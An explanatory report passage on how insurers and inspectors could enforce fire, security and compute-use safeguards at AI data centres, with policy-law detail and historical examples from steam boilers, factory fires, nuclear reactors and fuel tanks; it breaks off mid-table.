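# Insurance and third-party inspection as ways to enforce safeguards on AI data centres

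## What does it mean to enforce safeguards on AI data centres through insurance?

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, filled with chips made for training and running artificial intelligence. Enforcing safeguards on it through insurance means that an insurer agrees to pay for certain losses only if the policyholder keeps certain protective measures in place, and someone checks that it does. Insurers have long worked this way in other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists their usual tools: leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, pricing each customer's risk separately, monitoring, making cover depend on safety standards, and refusing to pay when the policyholder has broken the terms. Legal scholars call this approach "regulation by insurance". They disagree about how often it reduces harm, partly because insurance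 gives a company less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard.

### The site and the companies around it

AI developers train large models on training clusters of thousands of linked AI chips, usually in one data centre. A data centre can also run many jobs for several users at once, so the two are not always the same. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and other public evidence. The second largest it knows of, in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the site's capital cost so far at $39.3 billion. Epoch AI's figures are rough. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the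 true value.

At New Carlisle, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic, an AI developer, uses them. Amazon is therefore both the data-centre owner and the cloud provider, the company that rents out computing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a different arrangement in Memphis, where SpaceXAI owns the chips and shares their use with Anthropic and another company, Cursor. The owner usually buys the insurance on the building and hardware, while the developer controls the model. A promise the owner makes to its insurer does not bind the developer unless their contract also requires it of the developer.

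Other companies supply money or carry risk. Lenders finance much of the construction. Blum and Lederer's *The big deal about data centers* describes private credit funds lending first, with looser insurance terms but at a higher price, and banks lending later, when they charge less but set stricter requirements. An insurer takes on a share of the risk for a fee, and a reinsurer insures insurers. A broker negotiates between the operator and the insurer, and works for the operator although the insurer pays the commission. This is a large job for a very large site, which is worth more than one insurer will take on. The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac* reports that cover is often spread among dozens of insurers and reinsurers. Any demand for a safeguard has to survive the negotiation among them. An auditor examines an organisation and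 reports the findings to whoever commissioned the report.

### What the safeguards protect

Some safeguards protect the site and its equipment. Operators like to put lithium batteries close to the AI chips because builders think this steadies the power supply, but Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market* notes that it also makes a battery fire more likely to reach the most expensive hardware in the building. One such safeguard is a fire-resistant wall between the batteries and the chips, which an engineer can inspect in person.

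Other safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. For example, every account that can read the weights can be required to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password). *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists multi-factor authentication among the controls that cyber insurers have generally come to require. Insurers would be extending a familiar requirement to an unusually valuable file, although multi-factor authentication alone would not stop a capable state. RAND, a research institute, grades protection for AI systems on a scale from SL1, which is enough against amateurs, to SL5, which is enough against the most capable states.

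The remaining safeguards limit what the chips are used for. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, discusses reporting and independently testing training runs above a threshold, which he puts at 10^26 arithmetic operations. One such safeguard would be a duty to report these runs before they start. Unlike a fire wall or a login rule, which protects against accidents or intruders, this duty would bind the operator and its paying customers.

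An insurer's own interest in enforcing safeguards varies across these groups. A fire wall saves the insurer money on the building it insures. Protecting model weights may also save it money, if some policy pays for the theft or for what a thief does with the model. A limit on training runs mainly protects outsiders, so the insurer gains only if it has agreed to pay for harm to them.

### The terms of a policy

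The premium is the price of a policy, commonly for one year. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a site has a deductible of $100 million and a limit of $4 billion. If a fire causes a $1 billion loss, the owner bears $100 million and the insurer pays $900 million. If the loss is $10 billion, the owner bears at least $6 billion. Some policies also set a deductible in time, covering lost business only after the first 12 or 24 hours of an outage. Liability policies often have one limit per claim and a higher aggregate limit for the whole policy period.

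The law firm Covington describes a hypothetical fire that could lead to claims on several insurance policies. A building system fails, batteries overheat and explode, the fire destroys racks of servers, and customers lose access to their computing. The data-centre operator claims for repairs and lost income on its property and business-interruption policy, which is first-party cover because it insures the policyholder's own losses. Customers sue the operator over the outage, and its professional liability policy may pay for the defence and the settlement. This is third-party cover, which insures what the policyholder owes to others. The contractor who installed the faulty system may claim on its own liability policy, and the customers may have first-party cover for losses caused by a supplier's breakdown.

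An exclusion removes a kind of loss from a policy's coverage. Morgan Lewis' *The AI Data Center Boom* (2025) points out that property policies often exclude the loss of electronic data. A thief who copies model weights also leaves the servers undamaged, so the building's insurer may have no money at stake in the theft.

A condition of cover, by contrast, puts a duty on the policyholder. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, from the association of US state insurance regulators, defines conditions as requirements the policyholder must meet to qualify for payment. According to BIBA's *General Conditions*, from the British insurance brokers' association, some conditions apply before the contract exists, such as honest disclosure, while others apply to a particular claim, such as reporting it properly. The conditions that matter most for safeguards apply throughout the policy term, for example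 a duty to maintain certain standards. An exclusion can have the same practical effect as a condition. Cyber policies often exclude incidents that result from the policyholder's failure to follow security measures, as Morgan Lewis observe, though a customer can sometimes negotiate, or "buy back", that cover.

Who owns the insurer matters too. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, so each developer in a mutual for AI developers would help pay for the others' accidents. A captive belongs to the company it insures. It can attach conditions to its policies like any other insurer, but the parent company is largely promising itself that it will meet them.

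### The chain of enforcement

In a hypothetical case, a bank will lend on a new site only if the owner insures it against fire, and the insurer will write the policy only if a fire-resistant wall separates the batteries from the chips. The insurer's engineer visits and reports batteries in the chip hall. The insurer says it will withdraw the cover unless the owner moves them within ninety days. Losing the cover would put the owner in breach of the loan. Each of these steps can fail, and they are less reliable for safeguards on model weights or computing than for fire safety.

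The chain starts with someone who refuses to deal with an uninsured operator. A law or a port rule can do this very effectively. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from a Washington think tank, gives the example of oil tankers, which cannot dock at nearly any major oil terminal without liability cover; when ships carrying Iranian oil lost access to it, Iran's exports fell sharply. Lenders can close the same gate. Blum and Lederer cite reports from March 2026 that investors including Blackstone had passed on data-centre debt because the sites had too little insurance. Customers are another source of pressure. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, argue that smaller AI vendors need insurance to win corporate contracts, and need the insurer's safeguards to get the insurance. (All three work for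 or advise the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops standards and audits for AI insurance, so they have a stake in the argument.)

But the richest operators can often do without insurance. Companies such as Amazon and Oracle can carry a lot of risk themselves, and Rosanes (2026), in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*, reports that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus, the largest class of site, may be uninsured. Lenders' insurance requirements also leave a gap, because lenders are concerned with their collateral. They will insist on cover for fire and storm, but they have much less reason to care about a stolen model or an undeclared training run that leaves the building standing and the rent paid.

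Insurance can enforce safeguards only if the insurer asks for them. Cyber insurers already do this. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* describes the lengthy questionnaire that applicants receive about their processes and safeguards, and proposes a similar arrangement for AI risks. But it is easier for an insurer to exclude the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that some insurers are moving towards excluding AI-related harms, while others sell dedicated AI cover. An insurer that excludes a harm pays nothing when it occurs, so it has no financial reason to ask about the safeguards against it.

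Insurance conditions on how AI chips are used are, at present, a proposal. The law professor Gabriel Weil sets it out in some detail in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He wants the law to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, and suggests that insurers could then govern developers' activity through rules in the policy. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year. A large change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, would require the insurer to reassess the risk and set new terms. Weil compares this with insurance for workplace injuries, where the employer pays a premium based on its estimated payroll and settles the difference at the end of the year. The comparison is helpful for pricing but less so for checking what a developer has done, because payroll leaves tax and wage records, while a training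 run may leave no records that outsiders see.

Someone then has to check that the safeguards are in place. Inspection is so routine for boilers and electrical machinery that the regulators' glossary counts it as part of the cover. Cyber insurers used to rely on annual questionnaires alone, but according to Trout they now also scan their customers' systems continuously for weaknesses. The check fails if the inspector only reads the policyholder's own answers or has no way to see the safeguard.

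Last, failing a check must have consequences. The insurer can charge more, raise the deductible, set a deadline for repairs, decline to renew, or refuse a later claim. Where a loan or a major contract depends on the cover, losing it may cost far more than any premium. But an operator in a hurry may find a higher premium cheaper than a delay, and an insurer may be lenient with a customer it wants to keep. Refusing a claim may also fail in court, because courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour, as Trout notes. Losing liability cover is also a weaker threat to a company that could never pay the full damages anyway, which lawyers call a "judgment-proof" company.

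### Three kinds of inspector

The same engineer could inspect a site with the same checklist for the insurer, the operator or the state. These arrangements differ in who pays for the visit, who suffers if the engineer misses something, and what can follow from a bad report.

| Inspector | Sent and paid by | Cost of missing a fault | After a failed check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurer's inspector | The insurer | The insurer may have to pay claims, up to the policy limit | Dearer cover, narrower cover or none |
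| Auditor hired by the operator | The operator | Damage to the auditor's reputation, perhaps loss of a licence | No certificate, though the operator may try another auditor |
| Government inspector | The state | Political blame, but no claim to pay | Orders, fines or a shutdown, where the law allows them |

An insurer's inspector has access under a contract, so an operator can end the visits by dropping the policy. A government inspector does not need the operator's consent if a statute grants access. Some current proposals combine features of both. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress under which the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI companies, and the commerce secretary could restrict a company's development work in the face of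 an imminent catastrophic risk. The staff of a licensed IVO would still not be government inspectors, since, as Weil points out, the developer would typically choose and pay the IVO under proposals of this kind. An insurer could hire the same IVO, which would then report to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

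## How can a condition in an insurance policy change what the operator does?

A condition in an insurance policy changes what an operator does if breaking it would cost the operator more than keeping it. Much of the cost of breaking it comes before any accident, during the yearly cycle of applying for cover, passing a survey and renewing. A hypothetical example shows the order of events.

### One policy year

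Suppose the operator of a training cluster wants a liability policy, starting on 1 January, that would pay outsiders for harm done with stolen model weights. In its application in October, the operator describes the site, staff and customers, and states that every account that can read the weights uses multi-factor authentication.

In November the insurer sends an engineer to survey the site. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments, partly because they collect the kind of detail such surveys provide. A condensed version for the Cato Institute describes pollution insurers sending engineers to examine how landfill operators build their sites and dispose of waste. At the data centre, the engineer finds thirty maintenance accounts that can access the model weights with only a password, and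 an emergency exit from the server hall with no alarm. The survey report recommends fixing the accounts before the policy starts and fitting the alarm by 31 March. The operator does not have to follow these recommendations, but the insurer can refuse to sell the policy if the operator ignores them.

An insurer can also influence the operator through the price of the policy. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare premiums to a tax on risk. The insurer sets a discount for customers who fit an alarm, without having to decide whether every customer should have one, and each customer can then work out whether the alarm is worth buying. This works for cheap precautions but works badly for expensive ones, because the whole premium may be smaller than the cost of the safeguard. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, with some large and complex risks costing about ten times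 as much. At the typical rates, a policy with a $500 million limit costs between $250,000 and $2.5 million, so even waiving the whole premium would not cover a safeguard that costs $5 million a year.

The insurer therefore writes both repairs into the policy as conditions. In December it "binds" the cover, which commits both sides to the terms.

In May the operator decides to let a second company train models on the cluster, which gives forty more engineers a possible route to the weights. If the policy requires notice of such changes, the insurer can ask for new controls or a higher premium before it agrees to cover the new arrangement. If the operator doesn't report the change, the insurer may not find out until there is a claim.

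In September a thief copies the weights and uses the model to break into a hospital group's computers. The hospitals sue, and the operator passes the claim to its insurer. An adjuster then compares the application with the operator's login records, perhaps the first time anyone has done so. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend waiting until a claim to check, because checking every application in advance is expensive, while checking only the few customers who claim is cheap and still gives every customer a reason to tell the truth. That reasoning suits burglaries and car crashes better than the theft of model weights, because refusing the claim does not get the weights back and leaves the hospitals to recover what they can from the operator.

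When the operator applies to renew its policy, a record without claims is much weaker evidence of safety than it is for a driver, who usually gets a discount for one. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1%, an operator with no safeguards will still avoid one in 99 years out of 100, on average, so the insurer has to rely on the engineer's next visit.

### What the insurer can do about a breach

An insurer can respond to a missing safeguard in several ways, from charging more to leaving a claim unpaid.

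| Response | When the insurer can use it | What the operator loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher premium or deductible | When it quotes, renews or agrees a change | Money |
| Exclusion | At the start or on renewal | Cover for one kind of loss |
| Suspension | From the breach until the repair | Cover for whatever happens in between |
| Cancellation | During the year, on grounds the law allows | All later cover, and perhaps a loan or contract that depends on it |
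| Refusal to pay | After a loss | The payment for that loss |

An exclusion enforces safeguards only if the insurer offers to lift it for careful customers. Insurers seem to be using exclusions to stop covering AI risks instead. CSIS cites a report from April 2026 that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

Cancellation during the year is a serious threat, so the law restricts it. New York's rules, in a copy from the agents' association Big I New York, let an insurer cancel when the policyholder violates a condition in a way that substantially and materially increases the hazard, or when the risk itself grows materially beyond what the insurer contemplated at the start. An insurer might be able to cancel because forty new engineers have access to the model weights, but probably not because the operator filed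 a form late.

The insurer's right to suspend cover or refuse a claim depends on which kind of promise the policyholder broke. The strictest kind is a warranty, which the policyholder must follow exactly. In Britain, a single breach of warranty used to end the insurer's liability permanently, even if the policyholder fixed the problem the next day. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, a breach only suspends cover until the policyholder remedies it.

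Suppose the operator fits the missing alarm on 30 April, a month late. In a very similar example, the law firm CMS explains that the breach may count as remedied because the risk of theft has fallen to the level first agreed. The insurer would owe nothing for a break-in in mid-April but would have to pay for one in June. But the Act also frees the insurer from paying for later losses attributable to something that happened during the suspension, so it would not have to pay if an intruder planted a spying device in April and used it in June.

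The breach must also have some possible bearing on the loss. In an example from the official notes to the Act, a building with the wrong kind of window lock is flooded, and the insurer should still pay. By the same reasoning, a missing door alarm would not excuse the insurer from paying for a theft carried out entirely over the internet.

American rules vary by state. The New York State Senate's *Warranty defined; effect of breach* sets out a statute that defines a warranty as a policy term that makes the insurer's liability depend on a fact that tends to reduce the risk, such as a working alarm. A breach defeats a claim only if it materially increases the risk of a loss that the policy covers. Insurers have won under this test. In a case on FindLaw, a policyholder had promised to keep a building locked and secured, but fire department reports helped show that it stood open with squatters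 inside, and the insurer did not have to pay. The Commercial Division Blog describes a bar that also lost after it had warranted "fully operational" alarms but had not set its burglar alarm.

Both cases depended on a simple physical fact, but a breach is harder to prove when the evidence is a recording. In the New York case *Anjay Corp. v Those Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's of London*, which involved a surveillance system, a tape had gone back into normal use, allegedly after the insurers gave the impression that footage from the day of the fire did not matter. Login records can be lost in the same way, so an insurer that wants to enforce a login rule also needs a condition requiring the operator to keep the logs.

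Some conditions give the insurer a much weaker remedy than a warranty does. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that when a "condition precedent" to liability is breached, the insurer can decline the claim while the contract stays in force. When a mere condition is breached, the insurer can only claim damages, which is of little use because the breach rarely costs it much. Calling every term a condition precedent does not reliably protect the insurer, since a court may decide that the label does not fit.

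A misstatement in the application is a separate matter because it was made before the contract began. In the invented case, the operator wrongly stated that all its accounts used multi-factor authentication. If the operator knew this was false, or did not care, British law lets the insurer cancel the contract from the beginning and keep the premium. If the mistake was innocent or careless, the remedy under the *Insurance Act 2015* depends on what the insurer would have done had it known the truth. If the insurer would have refused the risk, it can cancel the contract but must return the premium. If it would have charged $3 million instead of $2 million, it pays only two-thirds of the claim. Insurers used to make policyholders warrant every answer on the form, so even a trivial or innocent error could defeat a claim, but the Act abolished this practice for business insurance.

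### Does insurance make the operator more careful?

An insurer could use all these powers and still leave the public worse off, if being insured reduced the operator's care by more than the insurer's demands increased it. Trout points out that this effect, known as moral hazard, is usually greater for liability cover than for cover on a firm's own property. An owner whose building burns down suffers losses that no insurer can make good, so it has some reason to be careful even when insured, whereas the harm covered by liability insurance falls on other people.

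Ben-Shahar and Logue think that insurers can more than make up for this. They list eleven techniques, seven used before a loss and four after. Besides the familiar premiums, deductibles and refusals to insure, the list includes coaching customers, writing safety codes, paying for research and lobbying for stricter laws. After a loss, insurers also manage the claim, limit the damage, apply exclusions and recheck the application. Their central argument is that a company knows which precautions it has taken but often not how much each one reduces its risk, while an insurer can compare many companies. This argument is less convincing for the security of model weights, where there are few companies to compare and, as Trout concedes, nearly all the expertise is in the AI industry.

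Two leading sceptics, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, doubt that insurers reduce harm as often as this account suggests. Trout reports several of their objections. One is that a deductible should not count as a regulatory tool, because it is just the part of the loss that the company has not insured. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a good deal. Another objection is that if an insurer spends money making a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium and collect the benefit, so neither insurer has much reason to spend the money.

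Trout's model from December 2025 compares the two effects. (Trout did this research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.) It starts with an ideal world in which companies are rational, fully informed and uninsured, and the courts make them pay for the harm they cause. Each company then spends on care until another dollar of precaution would prevent just a dollar of harm. The model then adds distortions that usually reduce care below that level, such as a race for market share, overconfidence or the hope of a government bailout. Insurance reduces care further through moral hazard, while the insurers' efforts increase it. If those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, insurance has a net regulatory effect, meaning that there is less harm than there would have been without it.

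Insurance therefore cannot improve the level of care at a company that already takes the right amount. At most, the insurer can undo the moral hazard that its own policy created. Insurance can help only where something else has already made the company too careless.

One such distortion arises when a company is judgment-proof. A company cannot lose more than it has, so once the damages would bankrupt it, a worse accident costs it nothing more. An article in Noema applies this to an AI system that kills a million people. The developer would already be bankrupt, so it has no financial reason to prevent more deaths. How many AI companies are in this position depends on the size of the claim. Trout takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay that much. On Trout's 2025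 figures, several smaller developers probably could not.

### How large does the limit have to be?

Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion harm to outsiders from 1% to 0.5%. It reduces the expected harm by 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million a year, which is twice its cost. Whether anyone insists on it depends on how much of the $2 billion they would have to pay.

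| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected yearly saving | Worth $5 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society as a whole | $2 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| An uninsured firm with $400 million | $400 million | $2 million | No |
| An insurer with a $2 billion limit | $2 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| An insurer with a $500 million limit | $500 million | $2.5 million | No |

The firm with $400 million declines the safeguard, which is the right choice from its own point of view. The insurer with a $2 billion limit requires it. The firm pays the $5 million, but the insurer can afford to cut the premium by up to $10 million, so both can come out ahead. The insurer with a $500 million limit can offer a discount of only $2.5 million. If it required the safeguard anyway, a competitor could charge $2.5 million more for the same cover without the condition, and the firm would still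 gain by switching because it would avoid the $5 million expense. A $2 billion harm would still bankrupt the firm after the insurer had paid its $500 million, so the safeguard still saves the firm itself only $2 million. Together, the firm and the insurer save $4.5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

So which safeguards are worth enforcing depends on the policy's limit. In this example, the insurer saves enough to cover the cost of the safeguard only if the limit is at least $1 billion. A safeguard that had the same effect for $500,000 a year would be worth requiring under a $100 million policy. Trout has heard from people in the industry that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies above about $100 million, but an expensive safeguard can still cost more than it saves the insurer.

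Splitting the cover among several insurers can undo the effect of a high limit. If twenty insurers each take $100 million of the $2 billion, each saves only $500,000 a year from the safeguard. Together they still save $10 million a year, so one answer is to let a lead insurer set the terms for the rest.

The example also shows why the firm might never buy the larger policy. Without insurance, it expects to lose $4 million a year on average, which is 1% of its $400 million. Cover with a $2 billion limit would cost at least $10 million a year, plus $5 million for the safeguard. The firm will pay that only if a law, a lender or a customer requires it. This is the main argument for compulsory cover.

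An operator rich enough to pay the whole $2 billion itself gains the full $10 million from the safeguard, so it should buy the safeguard without an insurer's prompting. An insurer would make a difference only if the operator had misjudged the risk. For example, if the operator's managers believed that the safeguard cut the chance of disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%, they would expect it to save $2 million and would turn it down.

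Insurers can misjudge the risk too, and the arithmetic holds only if someone knows that the safeguard halves it. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that anyone will know this for most AI risks. Even after paying many claims, cyber insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earns no discount. If the safeguard in the example cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, even the insurer with the $2 billion limit would save just $2 million and should not require it. Trout answers that crude pricing still makes a company pay more as it does more, which could slow a reckless race. That may be right, but such pricing rewards an operator for running fewer chips and gives it no discount for securing them better.

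### Cheaper ways to avoid paying

The example assumed that the victims would sue and win. If they cannot, a liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to prevent the harm. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) makes this point in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, arguing that insurance will probably not work without liability.

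Even when victims can sue, an insurer can save money by making their cases harder to win. In most accident claims, the victims must prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Suppose that $1 million a year of legal preparation would halve their chance of proving it. The insurer with the $2 billion limit would save $10 million a year, as much as it saves from the safeguard, for a fifth of the price, but the chance of the disaster would stay at 1%. Paying for the lawyers would also weaken the insurer's reason to pay for the safeguard. With only half of the claims succeeding, the safeguard would save the insurer $5 million a year, no more than it costs.

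Something like this happens in cyber insurance. According to Trout, lawyers provided by the insurer sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder after an attack, because a written account of the failure could become evidence of negligence. The policyholder then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers lose out too, because their claims files may not record which safeguards were in place. At a data centre, the insurer's lawyers and engineers would disagree about keeping detailed access logs, which would help an inspector check the safeguards but also help the hospitals' lawyers prove that the safeguards had failed.

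Avraham and Porat (2023) go further in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, arguing that insurers can profit from keeping risks high because frightened customers buy more insurance. Other scholars dispute this, and an insurer that has already sold a policy saves money on every accident it prevents that year. The legal shortcut is the more plausible worry because it doesn't require insurers to conspire.

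Trout proposes strict (no-fault) liability for AI catastrophes, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Hiding evidence of carelessness would then gain the insurer nothing, and the $1 million of legal preparation in the example would be wasted. Strict liability would also give insurers more reason to raise the industry's usual standard of safety. Under negligence rules, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer has good reason to bring its customers up to the usual standard but much less reason to raise it. An insurer that covered the whole industry might even resist better safeguards at one company, because they would make all its other customers look negligent.

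Schwarcz and Wolff expect less from stricter liability. They think insurers may respond with symbolic safeguards that look good in court but do little for security. Even under strict liability, the hospitals would still have to show that the stolen model had caused the break-in. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that when an attacker uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. They would prefer laws that make companies report their risks and incidents, which Trout also supports. If the operator had to report a theft of weights, the hospitals would at least know that a stolen model was in circulation.

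## Have insurers' inspections made other dangerous industries safer?

The clearest measured success is with underground fuel tanks. Leaks in Michigan fell sharply after the state made tank owners buy private insurance, although the insurers influenced owners mainly through premiums and left most of the inspecting to the state. The work of insurers' inspectors is well documented for steam boilers, factories and nuclear reactors, but it is much harder to say how many accidents they prevented, because laws and engineering were improving at the same time.

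### Steam boilers

In the 1850s, a boiler exploded in the United States almost once every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. The worst explosion killed more than 1,800 people on the steamboat Sultana in 1865. Many factory owners regarded such disasters as acts of God, but members of a science discussion group, the Polytechnic Club, thought that insurance could help prevent them. According to Munich Re, they reasoned that a policy would give the owner a reason to have the boiler inspected and guarantee that the inspection was good. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which Munich Re now owns.

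In February 1869, Hartford's inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous, according to the company's report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. Twenty-two safety valves carried too much weight, and three of those did not work at all. When one inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer to test it, the hammer went straight through. Four boilers were beyond repair, and their owners were replacing them. Hartford accepted a boiler only once it was in good repair, so owners whose boilers failed inspection went without insurance.

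Many of the corroded boilers were in places where the law already required an annual inspection. Those laws required only a hydraulic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure, and this does not reveal scale or internal corrosion. Hartford sold a rival service, so it had an interest in pointing out the test's flaws, but a hole in a boiler plate is strong evidence. Unlike a public inspector, Hartford would also have to pay if a boiler it insured exploded.

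Only one of the 2,500 boilers in Hartford's care was damaged that month, and only slightly. This is weak evidence that inspections prevented accidents. If the country had 40,000 boilers (an invented figure), a group of 2,500 would have had about one explosion every two months at the 1850s rate, so a month without an explosion could easily be luck. Owners who volunteered for inspection were also probably more careful than the rest.

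States later used insurers' inspectors to enforce their boiler laws. After a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton in 1905, Massachusetts wrote detailed boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code a decade later. Many states now accept an inspection by an insurer's employee who holds a state commission, so an owner who gets a bad report can lose the legal right to run the boiler as well as the insurance. Explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, but the codes, better steel and the switch from factory steam engines to electric motors must all have contributed.

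### Factory fires

Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, protected it against fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused because it charged careful and careless mills the same rate. In 1835 Allen and other mill owners set up a mutual insurance company. The factory mutuals that followed this model inspected their members' mills, returned unspent premiums to them, and could turn away a mill that fell below their standards. Later in the century they promoted automatic sprinklers and heavy timber floors that burn slowly.

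Underwriters Laboratories tested products instead of inspecting factories. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with backing from fire insurers worried about the new electric wiring. Manufacturers later took over paying for the tests. Underwriters Laboratories left products that failed off its list of approved goods, and insurers or city inspectors could then object if they found one in a building.

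The factory mutuals had a reputation for low losses and cheap cover, but comparing their mills with others would exaggerate what their inspectors achieved, because the mutuals chose well-protected mills to begin with. Allen had improved his own mill before any insurer rewarded him for it. The mutuals' contribution also depends on how many owners would have fitted sprinklers anyway, which can't be worked out from fire records. Cities were also getting better water mains, building codes and professional fire brigades. The effect of Underwriters Laboratories is even harder to isolate, because approved wiring went into buildings everywhere, leaving few places without it for comparison.

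### Nuclear reactors

In a letter to a lawyer, American Nuclear Insurers (2021) described itself as probably the only seller of nuclear liability cover in the United States, with every commercial power reactor then running among its customers. Its staff include nuclear engineers and specialists in radiation safety. Besides inspecting reactors, they review incidents and examine planned changes to a plant, as American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering* sets out. What they find goes into an Engineering Rating Factor, which, according to Trout, can add a surcharge to the site's basic premium. The operator cannot avoid the surcharge by changing insurers. Reactor owners have to carry $500 million of private liability cover for each site, a figure given in NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and nobody else sells it. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is the federal safety regulator.)

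Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, insures nuclear operators against damage to their own plants. It employs nuclear engineers to work on loss prevention, and its members have a financial reason to care about each other's reactors. InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary* reports that NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium but has never done so. Members without a good credit rating must post collateral in case it does.

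NEIL also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. INPO sends teams to inspect plants and shares good practice among them, but it is not an insurer. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to harsh but private peer reviews and the close involvement of chief executives. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the unusual step of showing its warnings to the utility's board and to the NRC, and both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs.

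Claims Journal notes that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in the three years before 2010. This measures reliability, which also earns the owner money, and is at best a rough guide to the chance of a serious accident. There is better evidence that the insurers can recognise a dangerous plant. Trout reports that their Engineering Rating Factor correlates with NRC reports and with INPO's safety index, which is usually private. But the three bodies may not have reached their judgements separately. American Nuclear Insurers calls its inspections independent in *Engineering for Safety*, but adds that it stays in touch with the other two to avoid duplicate work.

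The insurers have also been good at judging the risk across the whole industry. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in about every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government's best-known estimate was one in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth, even though they had very few accidents to learn from. But pricing a danger correctly reduces it only if the price leads someone to change the plant.

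Public regulation is the main rival explanation for any improvement since 1979. The public and private sides of nuclear safety are so closely connected that the NRC and INPO jointly prepared the country's official account of its reactor safety, the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). In *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, Gudgel (2023) treats nuclear insurance itself as a partnership between the federal government, insurers and power companies. Nobody has a comparable group of American reactors that ran without the NRC, or without the insurers.

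Formal compliance can also hide safety problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal procedures because organisations overlooked uncomfortable knowledge. The paper also describes insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts paying more attention to how a nuclear company is run and less to whether it meets the minimum rules. That seems the right response, although good management is harder to inspect than equipment.

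### Leaking fuel tanks

From 1988, federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show they could pay to clean up a leak. Private cover was scarce or very expensive at first, according to North Carolina's environmental agency (DEQ), so Congress let states set up public funds instead. Insurance and state funds were still the two main ways to meet the requirement when the US Environmental Protection Agency reviewed them (EPA, 2014).

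The state funds typically charged $100 a year for each tank, whether it was new or rusting, and got most of their money from a tax on fuel. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with Illinois and Indiana, which also kept its fund, to test whether private insurance reduced leaks.

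Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's yearly base premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. For a station with three bare-steel tanks from 1975, one insurer in the study quoted $5,610 a year and another refused to insure it.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
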